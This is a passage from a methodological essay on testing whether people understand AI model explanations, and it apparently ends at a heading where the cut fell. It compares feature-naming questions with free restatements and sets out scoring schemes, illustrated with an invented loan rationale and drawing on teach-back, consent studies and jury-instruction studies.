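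The choice of questions also affects which explanation looks best. *Explanation Navigator* compared two chatbots that people could use while studying the charts. One told them when the chart couldn't answer their question. The other also showed them an explanation that could. On questions that the feature-importance chart could answer, people who had used the first chatbot later scored 79%, and those who had used the second scored 80%. On questions it couldn't answer, they scored 50% and 66%. If the study had asked only about ranking and present effect, the researchers would have judged the chatbots equally good. They recommend that studies deliberately include questions the explanation cannot answer.

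### In defence of closed questions

Closed questions take little time to answer and mark, and the marking is consistent. The 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* took 13 minutes on average to judge eight statements, rate four explanations and complete several questionnaires, and a computer can mark all the statements the same way. Somebody would have to read each of 200 restatements, and two readers may disagree. Closed questions are also fairer to people who understand more than they can write, such as the woman whose whole restatement was "payments bad, debt bad".

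A low enough cost could make up for the weak evidence from feature naming when a developer wants to compare two designs rather than assess individuals. Suppose a new design raises the share of people who understand from 50% to 70%. At the invented pass rates, the share who name the features correctly rises from 77.5% to 84.5%, and the share who pass the restatement test rises from 40% to 52%. To detect the difference reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), the developer would need roughly 490 people per design for feature naming and 270 for restatement. If a restatement costs more than twice as much to collect and score, the comparison costs less with feature naming.

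However, the calculation assumes that people who don't understand are equally likely to pass with either design. A new design might simply make the longest bar easier to see. More people would then name the right feature, and the developer would record an improvement in understanding that hadn't happened. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the error is in what the question measures.

Another reply is that some decisions need only a ranking. A loan officer with time to verify one item in a file needs to know which feature the model relied on most. An engineer may only want to know whether a postcode is near the top of the list. If the explanation is itself only a list of principal reasons, as in an American credit notice, it gives no connections between them to restate, so even a complete restatement would be little more than a list of names. The argument against feature naming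 applies to rationales that contain conditions and trade-offs, and to people who will have to use them.

Knowing that missed payments mattered most and the purpose of the loan mattered least won't tell a loan applicant what to do next, which she is likely to want to know. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* had to ask a chatbot at least ten questions, and 77.5% of their questions went beyond the explanation on display. Among people looking at feature-importance charts, the most common questions of this kind were about what to change. A language model sorted the questions, so these figures are approximate.

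The strongest reply is to accept all this and write better closed questions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people couldn't easily answer from general knowledge. Its 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a model deliberately trained on too little data, so some of the model's patterns were implausible, such as higher predicted demand in strong wind. Eight questions covered how the model behaved within particular ranges of a feature, and eight covered where it was most wrong.

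Participants answered about 48% of the questions on behaviour correctly, where guessing would give 20%, and about 33% of those on errors, where guessing would give 17%. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed, they knew roughly 35% and 20% of the answers. Kruschel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and the sample is small. But the scores are far enough from both chance and perfection to leave room for differences between participants, and someone who knew only about weather and cycling would have had trouble scoring as well.

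For the loan, a tester could likewise ask whether the same missed payments would add more, less or the same amount to the risk of an applicant whose debt was 25% of income. Someone who had only copied the longest bar would have no basis for an answer. Such a question is close to a prediction test, and it may be as good as a restatement for testing whether someone understands this particular link.

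Asking directly about the debt has two drawbacks. By mentioning debt, the tester hints that it affects how much missed payments count, and an applicant who had overlooked this may work it out from the question. People generally find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, a difference that also matters in tests of what patients have understood. The tester also has to anticipate each possible misunderstanding. An applicant might believe that the model marked her down because of her neighbourhood, which isn't among the five features. She could name the most and least important of the five, answer the question about debt correctly, and still believe this, because nobody asked about it. If she had to explain the decision in her own words, she would probably mention her neighbourhood.

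## What the restatement task asks of people

Explaining a decision in one's own words takes more work than picking an answer. Suppose the lender sends the applicant this rationale, invented like the rest of the case:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 63%, compared with an average of 30%. Your missed payments raised the risk most, by 22 percentage points, but they count this heavily only because your debt is above 40% of your income. The debt itself added 12 points, your short time in the job added 6, and the purpose of the loan added 1. Your savings lowered the risk by 8 points.

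To restate a model's explanation, a person has to read it, choose what to include, keep the parts in mind, relate them to each other and put the result into words. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, and not every mistake means she failed to understand.

### From reading to writing

If a loan applicant misreads the rationale for the decision, her restatement will probably contain a false claim, for instance that her savings counted against her. She also has to judge which details to include. The purpose of the loan moved the risk by only one point, so someone telling a friend about the decision would sensibly leave it out, but a tester who expected all five features would mark her down for the omission.

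She also has to remember five features, their directions and two links while she composes her sentences, so she may forget the savings while working out how to phrase the part about debt. Relating the parts is even harder. "I missed payments and I owe too much" gives two of the reasons correctly but leaves out the condition that joins them. Even if she has noticed the condition, she still has to put it into words, and a phrase such as "only because" is easy to get wrong, particularly in a second language.

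The tester sees only the finished answer. If the condition is missing, the applicant may have misread it, thought it too minor to mention, forgotten it, failed to connect the two facts, or not known how to phrase it. The tester can rule out some of these causes by making one of the steps easier.

Multiple-choice questions ease several of these demands. Poythress, Cascardi and Ritterband (1996), in *Capacity to Consent to Voluntary Hospitalization*, tested 120 people whom courts had sent to psychiatric crisis units in Florida. The participants heard two short paragraphs, on why people enter a psychiatric hospital and how doctors may respond when a patient asks to leave, and then had to recall the reasons and responses. On this task, 45% got full marks. On five multiple-choice questions about the study itself, 74% did, although those questions were based on a longer and probably less familiar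 text. Poythress and colleagues suggest that recall was harder because people had to retain the information and organise it before speaking, but the comparison can't prove this because the two texts differed.

They also point out that a fixed set of options can keep patients from giving wrong answers of their own. They see this as an advantage of multiple choice, because a patient who fails such a test could face involuntary commitment. But someone testing an explanation may want those wrong answers, since they show what readers took from it.

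### The same information, recalled and recognised

*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) compared the two kinds of answer using the same information. The study examined how well people with mental illness could make decisions about their treatment. Its participants were 249 hospital patients with schizophrenia, depression or heart disease, and 249 community members without these illnesses, matched to the patients by age, gender, race, education and occupation.

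One of their tests, Understanding Treatment Disclosures, consisted of five paragraphs about a disorder and its treatment, including the benefits, the risks and an alternative. Participants received all five paragraphs and then paraphrased what they remembered. The researchers next presented the same information one paragraph at a time. This time they tested understanding after each paragraph, with both paraphrasing and recognition questions. The average scores, out of 10, were:

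| Group | Paraphrase, all paragraphs at once | Paraphrase, one at a time | Recognition, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 4.74 | 6.18 | 6.89 |
| Their matched group | 6.09 | 8.40 | 8.38 |
| Depression | 6.57 | 8.01 | 8.72 |
| Their matched group | 6.69 | 8.72 | 9.22 |
| Heart disease | 6.65 | 8.35 | 8.75 |
| Their matched group | 6.61 | 8.08 | 8.96 |

Recognition scores were higher than paraphrase scores for the same paragraphs in five of the six groups, but by less than a point. Splitting up the text raised paraphrase scores by 1.4 to 2.3 points in every group. This suggests that people struggled more with the amount of information than with finding their own words.

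The order of the tests makes both differences hard to interpret. Participants had already received the whole text once before they got it in parts, so some of the improvement must come from repetition. They had also tried to paraphrase the information before they answered the recognition questions, which may have helped them.

The averages also don't show how often the same person did well in one format and badly in the other. Some people seem to have had trouble with more than expressing themselves, since 31% of the patients with schizophrenia scored 5 or lower even on recognition, compared with 5% of those with depression and 2% of those with heart disease. However, *Cues prove helpful to schizophrenia patients*, a trade press article, describes a study of consent in which patients with schizophrenia did worse than a control group on open questions but equally well on multiple choice. Their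 difficulty in that study seems to have been mostly with recalling and expressing the information.

None of these participants had read an AI explanation. Facts about a treatment's risks and benefits can mostly be understood separately, whereas the loan rationale depends on how its statements connect, so the difference between restating and recognising might be larger for the rationale. Splitting the text might also help less, because the applicant could restate each sentence of the rationale correctly without having to weigh her savings against everything else.

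To measure the difference for AI explanations, a researcher could give the same people a feature-naming question and a scored restatement of one rationale, then count how many pass only one. The restatement should come first, because a list of features would remind people what to write about. With an independent measure of understanding, such as questions about similar applicants, the researcher could also replace the invented pass rates used earlier to compare the two tests.

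### Teach-back

Medicine has the best-developed practice of asking people to restate information. In teach-back, a clinician asks patients to say in their own words what they need to know or do. If an answer reveals a misunderstanding, the clinician explains the point differently and asks again, until the patient can describe it correctly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends using teach-back with every patient. It warns that asking "Do you understand?" doesn't count, because patients tend to say yes even when they don't.

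AHRQ's training module *Teach-back* gives two versions of a conversation with a mother whose daughter Anna needs an antibiotic at breakfast, lunch and dinner for ten days. In one version, the clinician asks whether the mother has any questions, and she says no. In the other, the clinician asks what she needs to do at home. She says she should give Anna the antibiotic at every meal for ten days, then mentions that Anna is at school at lunchtime and the school doesn't like to give medicines. The clinician changes the dose so that Anna takes the antibiotic only at breakfast and dinner.

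The scene is a good example of a restatement, though it is made up and so isn't evidence that teach-back works. The mother replaces the three mealtimes with "every meal", which she could hardly do without understanding the instruction. She also thinks about whether she can follow it, which turns out to matter more than whether she has understood it.

AHRQ describes the task to clinicians as "checking how well you explained something, not testing the patient". Patients may hide confusion out of embarrassment, and a quiz would give them more reason to. If a patient's answer is wrong, clinicians should assume their own explanation was at fault. This assumption is partly tactful and partly practical, since a clinician can improve the explanation before the patient goes home but can't do much about the patient's education or memory.

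A developer can take the same attitude. If 30 of 100 readers leave out the condition about debt, the obvious fix is to rewrite that sentence. But a bank that uses restatements to decide which loan officers may work with the model is testing the officers, and it should tell them so.

Unlike a research test, teach-back also continues until the patient gets the answer right, so nearly everyone should end with a correct answer, including people who needed several explanations. A researcher who wants to compare rationales therefore has to record each person's first answer before correcting it. The number of further explanations a person needs could be a useful second measure.

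A person may restate an instruction correctly and still make mistakes in carrying it out. According to AHRQ, many patients who correctly say when they will take a medicine and how much still make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose. It therefore also recommends the "show me" method, in which the patient demonstrates the action, such as using an inhaler.

### Setting up the task

The tester has to decide whether people can see the rationale while they restate it. Because teach-back isn't a test of memory, AHRQ lets patients look at handouts as long as they don't read the text aloud word for word. The applicant can copy the rationale if it stays in view, but if the tester removes it, she may leave out the savings only because she forgot them, and that may look like poor understanding. The tester could instead remove the written rationale and leave the table of five features and their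 effects, so that she needn't remember that missed payments added 22 points but still has to supply the links. If people will have the rationale in front of them when they use it, as a loan officer probably will, it makes sense to leave it in view.

Waiting before asking for a restatement makes it harder for people to repeat the original wording, but they also forget some of the content. A delay is therefore mainly useful for finding out what people will retain, such as what a loan applicant will remember when phoning the lender a week later. If the tester also wants an immediate restatement, it should come from different people, because restating the explanation on the first day gives people extra practice at remembering it.

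Spoken restatements suit people who write slowly or badly, and an interviewer can immediately ask them what they meant, but somebody has to transcribe the recordings and deal with false starts and corrections. Typed ones are easier to collect from hundreds of people, and writers can revise them, but someone typing on a phone may stop after one line.

A required length affects what people include. If the applicant may use only 25 words to restate the loan rationale, which has about 75, she has to decide what matters most. Her choice is informative, but the tester can't assume she missed whatever she leaves out. A minimum length discourages answers such as "payments bad, debt bad", though it may also encourage padding. Asking for an answer of roughly the same length as the rationale is a sensible way to test whether someone understood all of it.

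Guiding questions help people who don't know what the tester expects. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a guide to measuring whether AI explanations work, note that people may not be able to describe everything they understand, or describe it well, but can do much better with some structure. They suggest, for example, asking the person to describe the main components or steps of the system. For the loan, the tester could ask what raised the risk, what lowered it and whether any of the reasons depended on another. Asking the last question tells applicants that one reason may depend on another, so those who missed this can look again. The tester can ask for a free answer first, then ask the guiding questions, and keep the two sets of answers separate.

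Naming an audience also helps. Without one, people may write for the researcher, who already knows the rationale, and leave out whatever seems obvious. Explaining the decision to someone who hasn't seen the rationale gives them a reason to be complete. For example, one of AHRQ's suggested teach-back questions asks what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. But a participant writing to a disappointed applicant may soften the bad news or add advice about paying off debt that isn't in the rationale.

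Some ban on copying is necessary, but a strict one would reward people for swapping in synonyms. Nobody can explain this decision naturally without the words "missed payments", and there is no better way to write 40%. The tester can let people reuse the feature names and numbers but ask them to write their own sentences around them. AHRQ warns clinicians that patients who repeat a clinician's exact words may not have understood them. But someone can also understand a sentence perfectly and see no reason to change it.

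Follow-up prompts help interviewers distinguish people who answered vaguely from people who didn't understand. The *3-Item version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, which asks people about the purpose, risks and benefits of a study, has instructions for following up on a first answer that is vague or suggests the person misunderstood the question. For the loan, "can you tell me more about that?" is a fair prompt, but "what about her debt?" reveals part of the answer. Interviewers should agree on the wording beforehand, because otherwise a helpful interviewer could get better answers than a brusque one from people who understood equally well.

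An instruction for people in an online study might read:

> The applicant has not seen this explanation. In your own words, tell her why the model rated her risk of default as high. Include every reason in the explanation, whether it raised or lowered her risk, and say how the reasons affect one another. You can look at the explanation while you write. You may reuse the numbers and the names of the reasons, but please write your own sentences. Do not add advice or reasons that are not in the explanation. Four to six sentences are enough, and spelling and grammar do not matter. We want to find out whether the explanation is clear. We are not testing you.

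The phrase "how the reasons affect one another" is a small hint to look for links between the reasons, though people still have to find them. Without it, many people would probably list the features and reasonably consider the task done. Asking for every reason keeps people from losing credit because they thought the purpose of the loan was too minor to mention.

Telling people not to add reasons can hide what they believe about the model. An applicant who believes that the model marked her down because of her neighbourhood may leave this out because the rationale doesn't mention it, but go on believing it. After the restatement, the tester can ask, "Do you think anything else affected the model's decision?" An answer about the neighbourhood would show what she believes without lowering her score for restating the rationale.

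### Other ways to draw out what people understand

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for finding out how someone understands a system. Restating is closest to the one they call self-explanation, or teach-back, in which people express their own understanding. But they want to know the user's mental model, meaning how the user understands the whole AI system, whereas a restatement test covers only one rationale. A person explaining the system can draw on everything they have seen it do, and there is no single text to check the answer against.

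Several of the other methods rely less on writing. In a diagramming task, people draw the parts of a system and how they affect each other. The woman who writes only "payments bad, debt bad" could draw an arrow from missed payments to risk, and a second arrow from debt to that arrow, which would express the condition exactly. But somebody has to teach her how to draw such a diagram. Card sorting, in which people arrange concepts by similarity, needs hardly any words, but it would show only that she groups debt with missed payments, which she could do without knowing about the condition.

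Other methods start from an explanation someone else has written. People can choose the version closest to what they believe, or look for mistakes in a faulty one. For example, the tester could change the loan rationale so that missed payments count heavily whatever the debt, and see whether the applicant objects. She needs to know the condition to spot the error, but she doesn't have to put it into words. But the tester has to choose the error in advance, so this method has the same weakness as a closed question. People can also list what is good and bad about a proposed explanation and then compare their list with an expert's.

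Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because people can do well on one and badly on another. They cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system weren't better at predicting it. In another study they cite, people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

To save work, they suggest giving such tasks to only 10 to 12 representative participants. If the results agree with how well those people perform with the system, later studies could measure performance alone. A sample this small is enough to discover common misunderstandings, but not to establish agreement. With 12 participants, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.8.

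Self-explanation also improves learning, as Hoffman and colleagues note, so a restatement task can change the understanding it is supposed to measure. An applicant may notice the condition about debt only when she tries to write about it. A lender would welcome this, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what people learn from reading the rationale alone, particularly if a prediction test follows. One solution is to have only half the participants restate the rationale before they make predictions, which also shows how much restating helped.

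### Verbal skill, second languages and effort

A restatement test may partly measure how well people write. Grisso and Appelbaum measured patients' verbal ability with tests of vocabulary, similarities between words and memory for strings of digits. Among patients with depression, verbal ability had a correlation of 0.46 with paraphrasing the whole text, 0.39 with paraphrasing it in parts and 0.34 with recognition, so it accounted for about 21% of the differences in the first score and 12% in the last. Among patients with schizophrenia, the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.12, 0.26 and 0.33. Verbal ability therefore matters, but these results don't show that it consistently matters more for paraphrasing than for recognition.

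People with a larger vocabulary probably also understand more of what they read, so some of them deserve their higher scores. It is hard to separate what they understood from how well they expressed it. A tester can have everyone restate a second text of similar length and structure about something familiar, such as why a bus was late. Someone who omits the conditions from that text too probably has trouble with restating in general. If they restate the bus text well and the loan text badly, they are more likely to have misunderstood the loan.

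Differences in writing skill matter less when a developer compares two versions of a rationale. If enough people are randomly assigned to each version, good and bad writers will be about equally common in both groups, so neither version is favoured. The differences still add noise, which means the developer needs more participants. They are a far more serious problem when the result affects an individual. A bank that barred a loan officer from using the model because of a clumsy paragraph might be excluding someone who understood the rationale perfectly.

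People working in a second language should be able to answer in their first. For teach-back, AHRQ recommends pictures and, where available, translation services. One risk of translation is that a good translator may turn a muddled answer into a clear one. If the rationale is in the reader's second language, a poor answer could also mean that she had trouble reading it, which is useful to know if the lender intends to send it to her in that language.

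Effort is harder to deal with. A participant who receives a fixed fee earns nothing extra for a fifth sentence, and may write "missed payments and debt" because that seems sufficient. Paying for a realistic amount of time and specifying a length should help, and a neutral request to add anything missing may help too. The bus text is also useful here, since a person who restates it in three words probably isn't trying. Random assignment doesn't fully protect a comparison, because a long and tedious rationale may make people give up. The developer might then conclude from the worse answers that the rationale was hard to understand, even though the main problem was boredom.

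### Answers written by language models

In an online study, a participant can paste the rationale into a chatbot and ask for it in different words. The result will probably be fluent and complete, but it won't show what the participant understood. It will also raise the score, unlike a lazy answer, which lowers it. People may be more tempted to use a chatbot when the rationale is confusing. If so, a comparison between two versions of a rationale could wrongly favor the more confusing one.

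A chatbot can also name the most important feature, but people have little reason to cheat on a question they can answer in a few seconds. Restating an explanation takes more work, which makes it better evidence of understanding but also makes it more tempting to have a chatbot write it.

Researchers can ask participants not to use a chatbot and explain why. Afterwards they can ask participants whether they used one, and promise to pay them regardless of the answer. Some will still not admit it, so the number who do is at best a lower limit on chatbot use. The survey page can block pasting or record how the text was entered. A paragraph that appears all at once is suspicious, but a participant can avoid this by retyping it from another window. Five sentences give detection software little text to analyze, and each false alarm removes an honest person from the study. Asking for a spoken answer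 makes cheating more awkward but doesn't prevent it, because people can read aloud from a screen.

It is probably more effective to ask about the answer as soon as the person has submitted it. If someone has written that missed payments count this heavily only because of the debt, the next page could hide the earlier text, set a short time limit, and ask what would change if the debt were small. This should be easy for someone who wrote the sentence, but harder for someone who pasted it, perhaps without reading it. The time limit has to allow for slow readers, who could otherwise look like cheats.

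A researcher can also estimate how many participants use a chatbot by having some of them do the task under supervision, in person or on a video call. Suppose that 40% of the supervised participants pass and 61% of the unsupervised ones do. If the two groups are otherwise alike and every chatbot answer passes, then about 35% of the unsupervised participants used a chatbot, because 35% plus 40% of the remaining 65% makes 61%. Supervision may also make people try harder, which would raise the supervised pass rate and make the estimate too low.

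## How restatements are scored

A scorer can compare a restatement with the rationale claim by claim, or give the whole restatement a mark out of ten. Checking each claim takes longer, but it shows where two scorers disagree, which is hard to tell when one gives a 4 and the other a 7. It also shows the developer which parts of the rationale people miss.

### Splitting the rationale into idea units

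The scorer starts with the rationale, before reading any answers, and splits it into idea units. Each idea unit is one claim that a scorer can check separately. Eight will do for the loan:

1. The model rated the applicant a high risk.
2. Missed payments raised the risk most.
3. Debt raised the risk.
4. Missed payments weigh this much only because the debt is high (link).
5. A short time in the job raised the risk.
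6. Savings lowered the risk.
7. The savings were too small to offset the rest (link).
8. The purpose of the loan hardly mattered.

The lender's letter only implies the seventh unit. A reader has to notice that the savings took off 8 points and the risk still came to 63%, about twice the average. The scorer can reasonably include this unit because it follows from the figures, but should decide whether to do so in advance. The list also leaves out the exact numbers, because an applicant who has forgotten the 22 points may still understand the decision. If the numbers matter, the list needs separate units for them.

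A scorer who writes the list after reading the answers may adjust it to fit them. If 30 people in a row leave out the condition about debt, she could easily persuade herself that it was a minor detail.

In *Jury Instructions* (1988), Steele and Thornburg had people called for jury service explain a judge's instructions in their own words. The score sheets listed only the elements with legal significance, because making every phrase a unit would have given trivial phrases as much weight as important ones. Choosing those elements requires judgement, and another pair of lawyers might have chosen different ones. Two people can reduce this problem by splitting the text into units independently and then settling their differences.

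The size of the units also affects the scores. Someone could split the second unit in two, one for the claim that missed payments raise the risk and another for the claim that they raise it most. An answer that contained both would gain a point, and the total would rise from eight to nine. Coverage of 60% on one rationale therefore can't be compared with 60% on another. To compare two wordings of the same rationale, a developer should use the same list of units for both.

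### Rules for vague and wrong answers

People rarely write sentences that match the list exactly, so the scorer needs rules for the doubtful cases. For the loan, they might look like this:

| What the person wrote | Decision |
|---|---|
| "Her payment history was the main problem" | Full credit for unit 2 |
| "Her savings played a part" | No credit for unit 6, because the sentence would be just as true if savings had raised the risk |
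| "It was the missed payments and the debt together" | Half credit for unit 4, because it joins the two without saying which depends on which |
| "The model disliked her neighbourhood" | No unit, and one false claim |
| "Getting her debt under 40% would take off more than 12 points" | One correct claim, because it follows from the rationale, recorded separately as an inference |

The last rule keeps the scorer from marking a correct inference as an error.

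Scorers also need a rule for lists of examples. An instruction might tell jurors to consider a witness's memory, manner and motives, and a juror might mention only memory. Robert and Veda Charrow, in *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), gave full credit for one item from a list. Steele and Thornburg did not, because they argued that the items don't mean the same thing. Either rule is workable, but the first will produce higher scores from the same answers.

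Scorers usually practise on some real answers first, because it is hard to foresee every doubtful case. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, drafted a scoring guide and tried it on 30 participants' answers. They discussed their disagreements, refined the guide, and then measured their agreement on 30 new answers. Using new answers matters because people who have just argued about an answer tend to agree on it the second time.

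### Coverage, accuracy and links

Three scores summarise how an answer compares with the list:

- **Coverage** = idea units stated correctly ÷ idea units in the rationale
- **Accuracy** = claims that agree with the rationale ÷ all claims in the answer
- **Link score** = links stated correctly ÷ links in the rationale

Suppose three people explain the loan decision to someone who hasn't seen the rationale:

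- **A:** "High risk, mainly because of missed payments. The loan's purpose hardly mattered."
- **B:** "High risk, mostly for missed payments, and also for her debt, her short time in the job and her savings."
- **C:** "High risk, mainly because she missed payments while deep in debt; missed payments alone would have counted for little. Her savings helped, but not enough."

| Answer | Coverage | Accuracy | Link score |
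|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 2 |
| B | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 2 |
| C | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 2 |

A would get full marks on a feature-naming question, since she correctly identifies the most and least important features. Everything she writes is true, but she leaves out most of the rationale. B includes more of the rationale but gets the savings backwards, listing them as a reason for the high risk. C never mentions the job or the purpose of the loan, but she is the only one who explains how the reasons affect one another.

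Combining these scores into one number can hide whether a person left something out or believes something false. If each false claim subtracts a point, for instance, A gets 3 points and B gets 4 − 1 = 3, although A only left out some reasons and B is wrong about the savings. A lender would want to know the difference, because A needs a reminder of the other reasons, whereas B might decide to spend her savings before applying again.

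A restatement can also get a good coverage score without including any links. Someone could write that the risk was high, that missed payments raised it most, that debt and a short time in the job raised it too, that savings lowered it and that the purpose hardly mattered. This earns 6 of 8, the same as C, because the two missing links are only a quarter of the units here. Reporting the link score separately solves this more openly than giving links extra weight, because nobody has to decide how many features a condition is worth.

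C's marks depend on a generous scorer. She mentions debt as part of the reason for the high risk but doesn't say that it raised the risk by itself, so a strict scorer could give her no point for the third unit. She also overstates slightly when she writes that missed payments alone would have counted for little, since the rationale implies only that they would have counted for less. If the scorer gave her nothing for the debt and half a point for the condition, her coverage would fall to 4.5 of 8, or 56%, and her link score to 1.5 of 2. She would still be ahead of B, though only narrowly on coverage.

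If the tester sets the pass mark at half the units, B and C pass. If passing requires both links and no false claims, only C passes, and only if the scorer is generous about "little". The more lenient rule would pass many people who haven't understood the rationale.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Two people should score the answers independently, without knowing which version of the explanation each participant read. Otherwise, a rater who hopes the new version works better might score its readers' unclear answers too generously. Shuffling the answers and removing the labels is usually enough, though a few answers will still reveal the version, for example by mentioning a bar chart that only one group saw.

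The simplest measure of agreement is the share of judgements on which the two raters agree. But raters would sometimes agree even if they marked the answers by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of their judgements, and each credits half of the units. By chance, both would credit a unit 25% of the time and both would deny it credit 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the raters achieved 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

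The same 85% agreement is less impressive if people leave out most of the units. If each rater credits 15% of them, chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, because both will usually write "not mentioned". Kappa then falls to 0.41. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, so the same raw agreement can get either label.

Qu and colleagues had three raters and measured their agreement with a version of kappa for more than two people. The raters reached 0.58, which Qu and colleagues describe as moderate, and one rater then scored all the remaining answers alone. Having a single rater finish the work is common because it halves the labour. If there are 200 answers and each is scored on eight units, one rater makes 1,600 judgements, and a second rater who scores a fifth of the answers adds only 320. But the person working alone may gradually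 become stricter or more lenient. Having the second rater score answers from both the beginning and the end of the pile can help reveal this.

Overall kappa can also be high even when raters disagree about links. Raters will easily agree on whether someone mentioned missed payments, and there are more units of that kind than links. The condition about debt is harder to judge, so kappa is worth reporting for each link. If too few people state a link for its kappa to be reliable, both raters should score that link in every answer.

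A moderate kappa, like differences in writing skill, matters less when a developer compares two versions of a rationale than when the result decides whether a loan officer may use the model.

### What unit scores showed about jurors

The jury studies are the closest thing to large-scale restatement tests, because jurors, like loan applicants, have to act on a text that somebody else wrote. Steele and Thornburg tested 60 people who were waiting for jury service in Dallas and had never sat on a jury. Each person heard five taped instructions, some in the standard legal wording and some in a plainer version, and explained after each one what they thought the judge meant. Nobody heard both versions of the same instruction.

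For each element on the score sheet, a correct paraphrase got 1, a wrong one got −1, and an omission got 0. Steele and Thornburg then reported the share of each instead of adding them up:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 12.85% | 1.50% | 85.66% |
| Plainer wording | 23.59% | 0.75% | 75.67% |

(Their text gives 24.59% for the plainer wording and reports a gain of 91%. Only 23.59% makes the row add up to 100%, so the gain was about 84%.)

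The first column shows coverage. The table also allows an estimate of accuracy. Jurors paraphrased 14.35% of the elements in the standard wording and got 12.85% right, so about 90% of what they paraphrased was correct. For the plainer wording, the figure is about 97%. Jurors therefore left out most of what they heard but were seldom wrong about the rest. The true accuracy was probably lower, because the score sheet had no way to record rules that jurors had made up.

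One of the five instructions shows why it is useful to score errors separately from omissions. It concerned the presumption of innocence, and misunderstanding it could send an innocent person to prison. Rewriting it raised coverage from 17.37% to 23.33%, the smallest improvement of the five, but reduced wrong paraphrases by about five sixths, from 3.86% to 0.61%. Judged by coverage alone, this rewrite would seem the least successful.

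Steele and Thornburg mostly treat an omission as a sign that the juror hadn't understood, but some omissions were probably failures of memory. People heard each instruction once, without the context of a case, and many complained about hearing it only once. Some said things like "I remember there were five things but I don't remember the other two." A person who says this has followed the structure of the instruction but forgotten part of its content. The comparison between the two wordings is more reliable than the percentages, because the same difficulties applied to both.

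The Charrows got much higher scores with a similar method. According to Steele and Thornburg, 35 people called for jury service in Maryland paraphrased 14 standard instructions and got roughly half of the content right. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions to remove the wordings that seemed to have caused trouble, including passive verbs, multiple negatives and abstract nouns made from verbs. They tested the new versions on 48 other people, whose comprehension was 35% better overall.

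People in Maryland didn't necessarily understand four times as much as people in Dallas, even though they restated half of the content rather than 12.85%. They heard each instruction twice, knew the facts of an imaginary case, and got full credit for one item from a list. The two studies also used different instructions. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* puts typical understanding among mock jurors at 50% to 70%, and attributes part of the variation to whether researchers used paraphrase or multiple choice. A coverage score is useful mainly for comparing two versions of a text when the same scorers apply the same rules to both.

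The Charrows could also trace people's difficulties to particular phrases, which an overall score would not have allowed. A developer can do the same with a model's explanation.

### Grading descriptions of AI systems

Researchers who study AI explanations have more often asked people to describe a whole system, so scorers have to compare the answers with what the system does.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people with no training in AI watch a program play a simple strategy game. The program had learned by trial and error to score as many points as it could, and at each of 14 decisions it had to attack one of four areas of the map. One group saw only the game. Another also saw maps of what the program was most sensitive to, a third saw bars showing the points it predicted for each choice, and a fourth saw both. At the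 end, everyone described the program's approach in writing.

Anderson and colleagues looked for 18 ideas, or codes, in people's descriptions of the program. Four basic ideas, such as the program's aim of getting the highest score, were worth 25% each. People gained a little for subtler points, such as that the program took its future score into account, and lost a little for errors, such as claiming that it tried to preserve its own health. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005).

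This scheme combines coverage and accuracy in a single mark, which makes it easy to compare groups, but a low mark could come from omissions, errors or both. Anderson and colleagues also worked out the point values during the coding, which leaves room for choosing values that suit the result. To check for this, they varied the values for the small additions and deductions, and the comparisons between groups hardly changed. Testers who use weights should run the same check.

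The individual codes were more informative than the total. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the program was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people noticed a fault in the program, which predicted a penalty for hitting its own side even when it attacked an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. Finding one such pattern among 18 codes is less surprising. People who had seen the maps were more likely to notice that the program behaved differently when it was about to die.

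Two raters coded a fifth of the descriptions, and one of them coded the rest. Their agreement was more than 80% on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both raters applied by the number at least one of them applied. The index ignores codes that neither rater applied, so it is stricter than the raw percentage of agreement. For example, if each rater applies four of the 18 codes to a description and they have three in common, the Jaccard index is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, although the raters agree on 16 of the 18 codes, or 89%. Kappa would be 0.68.

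Even 80% agreement on this stricter measure doesn't guarantee agreement on every code. Only eight people in the whole study mentioned the fault, so a fifth of the descriptions would contain one or two such remarks on average. The overall figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the raters would have agreed on this code, which produced one of the study's most interesting results.

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami used a simpler method in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), a study with more than 200 participants. They graded each participant's free-form account of how a system worked on an ordered scale from guesswork to a fully correct statement of its rules. Participants who saw explanations of why the system did something understood it better than those who saw explanations of why it didn't do something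 else. Such a scale is quick to apply and suits systems with a few short rules. But two people who each understand a different half of the rules get the same grade, so a developer can't tell from the grade what to explain better.

### Scores that measure something else

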